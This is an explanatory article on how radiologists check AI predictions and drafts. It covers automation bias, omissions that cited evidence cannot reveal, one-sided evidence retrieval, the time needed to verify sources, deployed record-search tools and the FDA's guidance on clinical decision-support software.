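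How much a mark on the image helps also depends on the type of error. If software wrongly reports a fracture and draws a box around it, the radiologist can examine the bone there. If it misses a fracture, it draws no box there, and its other marks may draw her attention elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study in which AI support raised radiologists' AUC from 0.93 to 0.97 while they looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Looking at less of the breast is efficient when the AI has marked every cancer, but radiologists can miss many more cancers when it has not. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, wrong all-clear suggestions cut readers' sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

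The most important difference is probably whether the evidence could have revealed the mistake. A hand-drawn heatmap with three colours may not show that the suggested category is one step too low, but a heatmap left over from the AI's original output might. This could explain why the Milan radiologists improved and those studied by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did not.

Clinicians may follow a wrong prediction even when the evidence shown with it reveals the mistake. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and AI predictions. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heatmaps accompanied these predictions, accuracy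 fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Some of those heatmaps marked features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density, which is common in old age. A clinician could have used this to reject the prediction only if she knew that a model can learn such a shortcut and recognised it in the coloured patch. She would not need that knowledge to reject a haemorrhage warning that cites an anticoagulant the patient no longer takes.

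## Which errors stay hidden when the cited evidence is sound?

Citations let a radiologist check what a model's output includes, but they don't reveal omissions. If a haemorrhage warning cites an anticoagulant, she can open the medication list and see whether the patient still takes it. But if the software misses the anticoagulant and shows no warning, there is no citation to alert her to the error.

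Research on automation bias distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a radiologist diagnoses cancer on a normal mammogram because the AI did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Sources can help with errors of commission because the radiologist can inspect the evidence cited for the wrong advice, but when the system gives no prompt, there is no cited evidence to inspect.

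### Cancers that the software did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% mentioned earlier. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they reread them with a commercial system that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The set included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms in healthy women.

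The two percentages refer to the 14 missed cancers. A typical reader found ten of them without the AI and between five and six with it.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded how often and for how long the readers fixated, or held their gaze on one spot. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI output did not change how readers fixated.

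These measurements probably explain only part of the mechanism, although the radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that they explain it. Fixations became about 6% less frequent, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

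The readers also became less willing to recall healthy women. They correctly cleared 39% of the false-alarm cases with AI and only 21% without it, although the AI's marks should have made them more likely to recall. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so with the AI, which displayed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them, or the readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain some of the lost cancers.

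An older experiment, cited in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), found a similar effect with different readers in each group. When CAD software missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it said cancer was present, compared with 46% of readers without it. *The message matters* adds that misses rise when the software highlights one area and the cancer lies outside it. A radiologist could therefore check the highlighted area, find it accurate and still miss a second lesion.

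Taib and colleagues want vendors to set thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also want no increase in the number of marks, which is hard to achieve with a lower threshold. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of local cases. Such tests can reveal missed cancers that the software's display would not.

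### Findings of absence

A finding of "no pneumothorax" applies to the whole chest, so the software has no region to point to. The radiologist can verify it only by searching both lungs herself, as she would have done without the software.

The same problem arises with text. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) includes a sample request to answer yes or no to each of a trial's eligibility criteria, with supporting evidence. Suppose one criterion is "no previous stroke". The software might answer "yes" because a doctor wrote that the patient had never had a stroke, or because no note mentions one. It can cite a supporting sentence only in the first case.

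A display could at least separate "the notes rule out a stroke" from "the notes don't mention a stroke". *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested a similar distinction on three constructed examples, in which a report supported a finding, contradicted it or never mentioned it. Two models, Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the same classifications in all five runs. Real notes are harder to classify because a phrase like "no acute stroke" doesn't rule out an old one.

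For images, software could mark the regions it examined and judged normal. If it outlined both lungs but left out the top of the left one, the radiologist would know to check there herself. But a complete outline would not prove that the model had examined the lungs well, and it might reassure her too much. In the closest test so far, a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heatmaps that marked supposedly healthy tissue in green did not significantly reduce errors.

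### Missing notes and copied mistakes

Evidence can also match a record that is wrong about the patient. If another hospital prescribed an anticoagulant last week and the local medication list doesn't include it, software that cites the list as evidence of low risk quotes it correctly but still misleads the radiologist. The relevant fact may also be in a part of the record that the software didn't search. Ahsan and colleagues searched free-text notes, so they would have missed a low platelet count that appeared only in a table of laboratory results.

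Copied text can make notes seem to confirm each other independently. A radiologist who opens three links and finds "on anticoagulants" in three notes may think three doctors confirmed it, when two of them copied the first. Ahsan and colleagues saw a related effect when they used a language model to judge evidence. The model wrongly accepted one risk factor for intracranial hypotension, which the search kept retrieving because it recurred across the patient's notes. Excluding that diagnosis raised the correlation between the model's judgments and the radiologists' from 0.34 to 0.51 for that set of evidence. Software could reduce the problem by grouping identical passages and showing the date of the earliest.

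Stating which records were searched would help with missing notes. The statement might read: "Searched 212 notes from 4 March 2019 to today. Did not search laboratory results. Found no records from other hospitals." In the VeriFact study, Chung and colleagues gave the clinicians who labelled statements a list of each patient's notes with the date, time, type and hospital admission. A similar list could accompany a prediction, though a patient with 359 notes would need a shorter version, grouped by type and year.

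Coverage alone doesn't show how much a search misses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an important fact in their notes, and the software finds it for 70% of them, which was Flan-T5's success rate on the notes that radiologists had flagged. It then displays "nothing found" for 860 patients, and 60 of those messages, or about 7%, are wrong. A radiologist could use that error rate only if the developer had measured and displayed it.

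Software can also list the inputs it lacks, such as an earlier scan for comparison. Regulators also ask for this disclosure. In *EHR-RAG* (2026), a language model looks for such gaps during the search. After each round, it compares the evidence found so far with the clinical aspects the question normally requires. If one is missing, the model writes a new query of at most 15 words about that aspect alone. The query must not mention the predicted outcome, so for the haemorrhage patient the model might search for the platelet count but not for signs of bleeding.

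This method finds gaps that the model can anticipate. It would probably detect that no platelet count had been retrieved, but it could easily miss that the patient fell last night, because there is no general reason to expect a fall. Showing the queries that returned nothing would give the radiologist a short list of things to ask the referring doctor.

### The demyelination case

Cited evidence can be true and relevant but one-sided. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of a disease, and the software cites two facts that each double the odds, raising the risk to 50%. If the record also contains a biopsy result that divides the odds by 20, the risk is about 5%, but a radiologist who checks the two citations will find nothing wrong.

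Ahsan and colleagues queried one patient's record for evidence of demyelination. On an MRI scan, demyelination can look much like a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and doctors often need a biopsy to tell them apart. The record contained a pathology report with test results that made demyelination less likely and were most consistent with a glioma.

The radiologist who assessed the case preferred the older search to both language models because it helped confirm that the patient had a glioma rather than demyelination. All the evidence rated useful or very useful came from the pathology report.

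The difference probably comes from how each method selects text. The older search copied the sentences closest in meaning to a list of risk factors for demyelination. A sentence that rules out a disease uses many of the same words as one that diagnoses it, so it can rank highly.

The two-step prompts given to the language models retrieve only evidence that supports a diagnosis. If the diagnosis in question is demyelination and a pathology report points to a glioma, the right answer to the first question is "no", so the software displays nothing from that report, even though it contains the best evidence against demyelination. After a "yes", the second prompt asks only for supporting evidence.

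This was one patient, so the case can't show how often a search hides counterevidence. But the same prompts were used for every diagnosis.

### Why a request for support invites confirmation

A long record contains something in favour of almost any diagnosis. Suppose a disease has 20 risk factors, and each is present in 10% of people without the disease, independently of the others. A search for supporting evidence would then find at least one risk factor in 88% of those people (1 − 0.9²⁰).

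People can make the same mistake when they search for themselves. Confirmation bias, as *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes it, is the tendency to seek evidence for a hypothesis, interpret unclear evidence in its favour and discount what contradicts it. In 2011, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, reported an experiment in which psychiatrists read about a patient who seemed to have depression but actually had Alzheimer's disease. They could then ask for more detail on any of 12 items, six of which pointed to each diagnosis. *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* gives the results:

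| Items the psychiatrist mostly chose | Share of psychiatrists | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| For the initial diagnosis | 13% | 30% |
| Balanced | 44% | 53% |
| Against the initial diagnosis | 43% | 73% |

There were 75 psychiatrists, according to NEJM Clinician, so only about ten looked for confirmation. The psychiatrists also chose their own strategies, so those who looked for confirmation may have been surer of the wrong diagnosis to begin with.

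Only 13% of these psychiatrists searched mainly for confirmation, and confirmation bias may be rare in some kinds of diagnostic work. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* detected it in 0.7% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 10.7% for anchoring (relying too heavily on initial information). But software that searches only for supporting evidence does so every time, even for a radiologist who would have looked for evidence against her own idea.

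Language models can add a bias of their own. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. A model could propose a sequence, learn whether it fitted the rule, and then guess the rule. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess. If the guess is "even numbers in rising order", for example, 8, 10, 12 fits it, but that sequence also fits the rule "rising order". Proposing 1, 2, 3 would separate the two, because it fits only the second.

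The radiologist's question can also influence the answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes "content steering", in which a model incorporates a diagnosis that a clinician mentioned into its later output. If a radiologist types "demyelination" and receives a paragraph supporting it, she may take this for a second opinion even though it partly repeats her own suggestion.

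### Right facts, wrong conclusion

A model can have all the facts and still reach the wrong diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient taking the antibiotic co-trimoxazole and the antiviral valaciclovir. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred that the patient had HIV and focused on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. Doctors also routinely prescribe both drugs to prevent infection after chemotherapy or a transplant, and the more likely diagnosis was a relapse of lymphoma.

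A link to the medication list would have confirmed both drugs. To catch the error, the reader needed to know the other reason for prescribing them, which a blood specialist would know but a radiologist might not. Similarly, a reader who doesn't know that calcium suggests an old clot could take the calcified clot in the earlier example as proof of a new stroke.

Software can make such errors easier to spot by showing the inference as a separate claim. "Takes co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir" would link to the medication list, while "probably has HIV" would have the label "inferred from these drugs". The reader would then see that no note records an HIV diagnosis.

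### Searching for evidence against a diagnosis

To counter one-sided evidence, the software could follow each search for support by asking what in the same note makes the diagnosis less likely, even when the first answer was "no". In the demyelination case, this would probably have brought up the pathology report. But this question is also leading and could prompt the model to invent counterevidence, so the radiologist would need links to the evidence on both sides.

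Allowing negative contributions to a risk score, as the additive model built by McInerney and colleagues does, is not enough to ensure that the score reflects evidence against the disease. The model's snippets come from the same kind of prompts, which may never retrieve a note containing that evidence.

Instructions can reduce a model's tendency to seek confirmation. When Jhaveri and colleagues added instructions originally designed to counter this bias in people, models discovered an average of 56% of the hidden rules in number puzzles, up from 42%. The models still missed nearly half the rules, and the improvement may not apply to work with patient notes.

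Another option is to search for rival diagnoses. *Less Likely Brainstorming* (2023) trained language models to suggest less likely diagnoses to radiologists, but its developers did not consider the method ready for clinical use. If such a tool had suggested glioma, even a search for only supporting evidence could have retrieved the pathology report.

*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested a display of evidence for two opposing diagnoses. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for vertebral fractures on 18 difficult X-rays. They recorded a diagnosis, then saw one heatmap supporting each answer, but no recommendation. Experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate on complex cases, but less experienced ones benefited less, possibly because they had too much to weigh up.

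The experiment can't show whether two heatmaps are better than one, because it compared this display with no help at all, and the second diagnosis always came after a second look at the image. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi plans to compare the display with a single recommendation, and expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses because it is simpler to use.

In that plan, the arguments for each diagnosis are meant to persuade and need not be factual. That approach would suit sourced predictions poorly, because each side should contain only passages from the record. Two columns of equal length could also make a one-sided case look balanced. If a biopsy has settled the question, the display should show it first and not search for as many points on the other side.

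### Reading the scan before seeing the output

Radiologists can guard against some omissions by interpreting the scan before they see any AI output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the output and could revise them.

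| | Output from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Findings missed when the AI was wrong* | 27% | 25% |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

Reading first made the radiologists rely less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It made little difference to how many findings they missed when the AI was wrong, and with so few participants, the two-point gap could easily be chance. Most of the apparent protection came from fewer false alarms.

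The radiologists who first read the images without the AI changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which it disagreed with them, although the AI alone was 94% accurate and outperformed both groups. An unaided first read can therefore lead radiologists to reject correct advice.

Research on visual search gives some reason to expect a larger benefit for omissions. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier experiments in which people relied too heavily on CAD marks, particularly when the marks appeared at the start instead of after an initial decision. But in the Milan experiment, radiologists gave up about a third of their correct first readings after seeing a wrong recommendation. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* includes a case in which a physician identified a lung cancer, then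 withdrew the finding because the software had not marked it.

Pesapane still recommends that radiologists first read the scan without the AI, and write a one-line note whenever they disagree with it. After a year, those notes would show where the software tends to fail in that department, but they would not reveal findings that both had missed. Reading the scan unaided also can't supply a missing history. A radiologist who doesn't know about last week's anticoagulant will interpret the faint bright patch without that information, whether she reads the scan before or after seeing the AI's output.

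## How long does checking take, and does it fit the working day?

A radiologist who interprets every scan unaided, opens every link and looks for counterevidence would be hard to mislead but would get through fewer scans. The best measurements of this trade-off come from draft reports, which a model writes and the radiologist corrects before signing. If she spends more time opening sources than the draft saves, the software slows her down.

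### Drafts with planted errors

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader edited a draft report for half of the scans and a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the scans' original reports and inserted one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding, into half of the drafts.

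The median time from opening a case to signing the report was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with the draft, a fall of 24%. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors per signed report with the template and 0.27 with the draft. That is about 11 errors in 29 reports against 8 in 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy therefore didn't visibly drop, but only about 15 of the signed reports started from a faulty draft, which is too few to show how well readers catch errors. The drafts without planted errors were also probably better than a real model's, because GPT-4 worked from the original reports. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

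The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not the finding was correct. This would help a reader notice an invented finding. If the draft left a finding out, the reader would see only the usual, unhighlighted sentence about normal anatomy.

The time saved varied a lot between readers. One reader's average fell from 717 to 398 seconds. Another's rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, although that reader's median fell slightly.

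### Drafts in a working hospital

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied AI-drafted X-ray reports in ordinary use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025). They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the drafting software. The draft appeared as text in the radiologists' usual reporting software.

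The average time per X-ray fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or by 15.5%. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no difference in accuracy. Later corrections were about as rare with a draft (17 reports) as without one (16), but these count only the errors that somebody noticed.

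In the study by Huang and colleagues, radiologists chose when to use the draft instead of having X-rays assigned at random, and they may have chosen it for easier cases. A department-wide speed-up is a less likely explanation, because colleagues who didn't use the software showed no change. Several of the authors have applied for patents.

The radiologists did more than sign the drafts. For a typical chest X-ray, their edits amounted to about 31 words for every 100 in the draft, and for other X-rays, about 63. Some of those edits were probably stylistic.

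Users' impressions can differ greatly from the measured saving. In *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025), Samir Abboud, a Northwestern radiologist and co-author of the study, says the software "doubled our efficiency". Doubling would have cut the average to about 95 seconds, but it fell to 160. He may have been thinking of his own fastest cases, or people may notice the typing they avoid more than the time they spend checking.

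Readers can also save time by checking less. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists used AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. During the experiment, their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that growing confidence explains these changes and want further studies of how that confidence affects diagnoses. Practice with the software could also explain the faster reading, but an average of 19 seconds leaves little time to open a source.

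### Aidoc's First Read

Aidoc has announced more favourable results for First Read, its investigational system for drafting reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. The announcement, published by Imaging Technology News as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), describes a preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases. Independent specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read.

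| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray reports with such a discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

If the cases in the two groups were equally difficult, First Read prevented about 20 important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 per 1,000 X-ray reports. Huang and colleagues found no such improvement with their drafts. The First Read results are a company's early figures on its own product, so they need independent confirmation. First Read was also compared only with unaided reporting, so the results can't show whether linking a draft to its evidence would improve reports.

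### A time budget for opening links

The chest CT drafts that Acosta and colleagues tested saved readers 138 seconds per scan, even after the time spent comparing the drafts with the images. If a developer added links to sources, any time spent on them would reduce that saving. Assuming that opening and reading a source takes 15 seconds, checking about nine claims would use up the saving. The normal template in the experiment has about a dozen statements, so checking a source for each would take three minutes and make the draft slower than the template.

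The table gives the approximate number of checks that would use up the saving in two of the studies.

| Time per check | Chest CT drafts (138 seconds saved) | Northwestern X-ray drafts (29 seconds saved) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 28 | 6 |
| 15 seconds | 9 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | Less than 1 |

The time per check depends heavily on where the link opens. In tests of *CARE* (2026), software that flags possible mistakes in medical summaries, three clinicians checked summaries against their source documents and corrected the summaries, taking about 8 seconds per source sentence. At that pace, a radiologist could check one highlighted sentence in 8 seconds, but a 40-sentence note would take her more than five minutes, over twice the time the CT draft saved. She would probably skim the note and might miss the line saying that a doctor had stopped the drug.

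A chest CT can have hundreds of slices. If a model's output mentions a small nodule in the right lung but doesn't link to it, the radiologist has to scroll until she finds it. A link that opens the correct slice with a box around the nodule lets her start judging it immediately.

Even with good links, a busy reader will check only some of the claims, and the benefit depends on which ones. Suppose a summary has 30 statements with an average 5% chance of being wrong, which gives 1.5 expected errors. A reader who checks nine statements at random would find 30% of the errors on average. If she can pick nine that are twice as likely to be wrong as the average statement, she would find 60% of the errors.

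Readers tend to check statements that surprise them, which catches errors that look odd. But invented evidence often fits the suspected disease, so a reader who opens citations only for surprising statements would miss it.

Software can help by suggesting where to look. In the *CARE* tests, clinicians working without the software noticed about half of the important facts missing from the summaries. With it, their own highlights and its flags together covered 79%, and the time per source sentence hardly changed. But only about 18% of the flags pointed to real omissions, and the three clinicians were co-authors of the paper.

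### Marks that add work

In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each detection is true.

In mammography, computer-aided detection may produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer detected. At five seconds a mark, dismissing them would take roughly three to six hours. Finding a cancer early may be worth that time, but the tool still adds work to the radiologist's day.

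A draft report replaces some of the radiologist's own work, while a detection mark usually adds to it. Langlotz compares drafts to the AI scribes that write up clinic visits, because in both cases the doctor no longer starts with a blank page. Checking is easiest when the doctor supplied the content herself. A Rad AI product, for example, writes a report's conclusions from the findings the radiologist has just dictated, so she can check them against what she remembers. It reportedly saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

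Two links in a haemorrhage warning save time for a radiologist who would otherwise have spent five minutes searching the notes. They add perhaps half a minute for one who would not have opened the notes, but they give her information she would have lacked.

### Record summaries with links

Duke University's health system has built and deployed Scout, a tool for searching patient records. A clinician types a question about a patient, and Scout searches the notes, laboratory results, medications and reports, then writes an answer with a citation for every claim. Clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the source and, for a note, the relevant passage. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

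In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties, none of them radiology. Each participant completed ten tasks based on real patients' charts, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record alone, in random order. Tasks took an average of 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 minutes without it. Senior physicians who didn't know which tool a participant had used scored the results for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and the work done with Scout was not meaningfully worse.

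This saving is more informative than the ones for draft reports because Gao and colleagues asked participants to verify their work when they used Scout, so the six minutes include at least some checking. Gao and colleagues describe such tools as moving work from searching to verifying.

A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrications. That compares well with the older models that Ahsan and colleagues tested, but if the claims were independent, a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6% would still be compatible with finding none in 187.

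Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, after a limited launch. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Surveyed users said they saved 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review, more than the 3.6 minutes measured in the trial, although their tasks may have been longer.

The median answer took 40 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes. A physician preparing for a clinic can do something else in the meantime. A radiologist who spends under three minutes on an X-ray can't easily wait that long, so the search would need to run before she opens the case. The Northwestern drafts were ready in a median of three seconds.

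In the Duke account, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke's team fixed this before clinical use by instructing the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses. For facts like these, extractive evidence is safer and quicker to check.

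Searching a patient's entire history cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the unlimited search in favor of a two-year window. An operation from five years ago would then appear only if a more recent note mentioned it, and a radiologist couldn't tell from the answer's citations that it was missing.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that links each sentence of a summary to one sentence in the notes. Clicking on a summary sentence opens the note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching line and highlights it. Forty-six people, four of them from radiology, tested the tool on invented patient charts. They rated it very easy to use (86 out of 100 on a standard scale) and complained that citations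 to whole documents leave them to search for the passage. Two of the three authors work for Abstractive Health, which makes such summaries.

The tool chooses the line by similarity, which doesn't guarantee that the line supports the summary. It converts sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the note sentence closest to the summary sentence, and labels the match "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. "She takes an anticoagulant" is very close to "She no longer takes an anticoagulant", so software like this could label a false statement "verified" and link it to the sentence that disproves it. A radiologist would see the mistake at once if she clicked the link, but the label gives her a reason not to.

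### How often clinicians open the sources

Published evaluations don't seem to report how often clinicians open the citations in a record summary. They give counts of users, tasks and minutes, and people's opinions of the links. Duke logs each Scout answer with its citations, so a hospital with similar software could probably record clicks too, although a click would not prove that someone read the passage.

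The closest measurements come from studies of other kinds of evidence. The radiologists studied by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues opened most of the heatmaps but seldom spent time on the chart of features. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, recorded how kidney specialists and obstetricians used AICare. This software predicts a patient's risk and shows it as a curve over time, with a ranked list of the factors behind it.

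In screen recordings from 12 of the clinicians, senior clinicians inspected points on the curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones and paged through the list of risk factors about twice as often.

| | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case, senior clinicians | 114 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Time per case, junior clinicians | 111 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Correct assessments, senior clinicians | 56% | 80% |
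| Correct assessments, junior clinicians | 73% | 60% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The times come from nine senior and three junior clinicians, and the accuracy figures from only five senior and three junior. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if checking takes time but improves accuracy, and if junior clinicians saved some of their time by skipping checks. A hospital that judged AICare by speed alone would conclude that it worked best for junior clinicians.

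### What to display, and when

Designers can keep the evidence on screen or show it only on request. The clinicians who tested the click-to-inspect tool liked reading a summary without permanent citation marks. Several AICare users found its risk chart "messy" or "overwhelming" when it displayed many measurements at once. Showing evidence on request avoids this clutter, but it relies on the reader to suspect a mistake before she has seen any sign of one.

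A compromise would be to show a few words of the source beside each claim, such as "operation note, March 2011" after "posterior fossa surgery". The radiologist would notice an outdated fact without clicking, and would open the full note only if they had a question about the date or type of source. This takes a second or two per claim instead of 15.

Showing all the evidence is impractical when a record yields dozens of snippets and the radiologist has time for only nine checks, so the software must put the snippets in some order. Ranking them by influence on the prediction makes good use of those checks, because an error in the most influential fact changes the predicted risk the most. But the most influential facts are not necessarily the most doubtful, so a display could also flag any snippet that the model generated with low confidence.

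The remaining choice is whether the radiologist sees the output before or after forming her own impression. Reading the scan first need not cancel the time saved. In tests of *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that drafts CT reports, radiologists made a careful initial review of each scan, and the average reported time for interpreting a scan and writing the report still fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. If they reviewed the scans as thoroughly as usual, most of the saving must have come from writing. These times are much longer than the ten minutes or less typical for the readers in Acosta and colleagues' study, so the halving may not carry over to routine work.

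The software can show the patient's history immediately, whereas a draft or a risk score needs to wait. If the radiologist sees the relevant notes when she opens the case and the predicted risk only later, she will already have read the evidence when the prediction appears, and checking it will take almost no extra time.

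## What do regulators and courts ask for?

American law gives developers a reason to let clinicians check a recommendation, because decision-support software that does so can escape regulation as a medical device. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

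1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as an ECG trace.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a clinician about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

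Decision-support software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and the FDA can require clearance or approval before anyone sells it. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

### Software that reads the image

Software that analyses a CT scan fails the first criterion for exemption, however well it displays its evidence. Marking that evidence, for example by drawing a box around a bright patch, is itself a form of analysis, since the FDA's examples of analysis include determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule.

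The FDA treats the text of a radiologist's report differently from the image. It counts "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present" as medical information, so software can use the radiologist's conclusion without analysing the image itself.

The third criterion also limits the software's output. A list of possible diagnoses or treatments meets it, but a single specific diagnosis normally doesn't. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements.

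One of the FDA's examples of this allowance is software that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. The allowance would not apply if the software also analysed the image to produce the findings or take measurements, or if the diagnosis relied on information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

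The table applies the guidance to five kinds of software, all based on the FDA's own examples.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities on a scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Searches a patient's record for signs of stroke and raises an alarm | Device | The output is specific and time-critical |
| Uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should move to a major centre | Device | The output is specific and time-critical |
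| Turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary and diagnosis | No intention to enforce | It gives one appropriate recommendation and leaves the image alone |
| Lists follow-up options after a radiologist reports low bone density | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis | It meets the first three criteria |

A developer has less security under the fourth row than under the fifth, because the FDA could change its enforcement policy without a change in the law.

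AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* suggests an opportunity for language models, but the opportunity is limited to models that work from text. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. The FDA does mention AI techniques as one of the approaches a developer might need to describe, but it gives no separate advice for model-generated text, such as a hallucinated history of heart failure.

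### What counts as a reviewable basis

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, the intended user and the patients it is for;
- the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
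- relevant information about the individual patient, along with what is known and unknown, such as missing or corrupted inputs.

The first three items are the same for every patient, so a developer could put them in a manual. They help a hospital decide whether to buy the software. Only the last item helps a radiologist decide whether to believe a particular warning, and it does not expressly require a link to the sentence the warning is based on.

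The FDA illustrates the level of detail it has in mind with an example about kidney failure. The software recommends treatments from practice guidelines, describes how the patient's information matches their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A haemorrhage tool might similarly display "brain surgery: yes; anticoagulant: yes; platelet count: missing". The radiologist would know which facts the software used, but not that the surgery took place in 2011 unless the display included the date.

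The guidance does recommend, in a footnote, that drug-interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source such as the official drug labelling. The radiologist could then check that a drug promotes bleeding, but not whether this patient still takes it.

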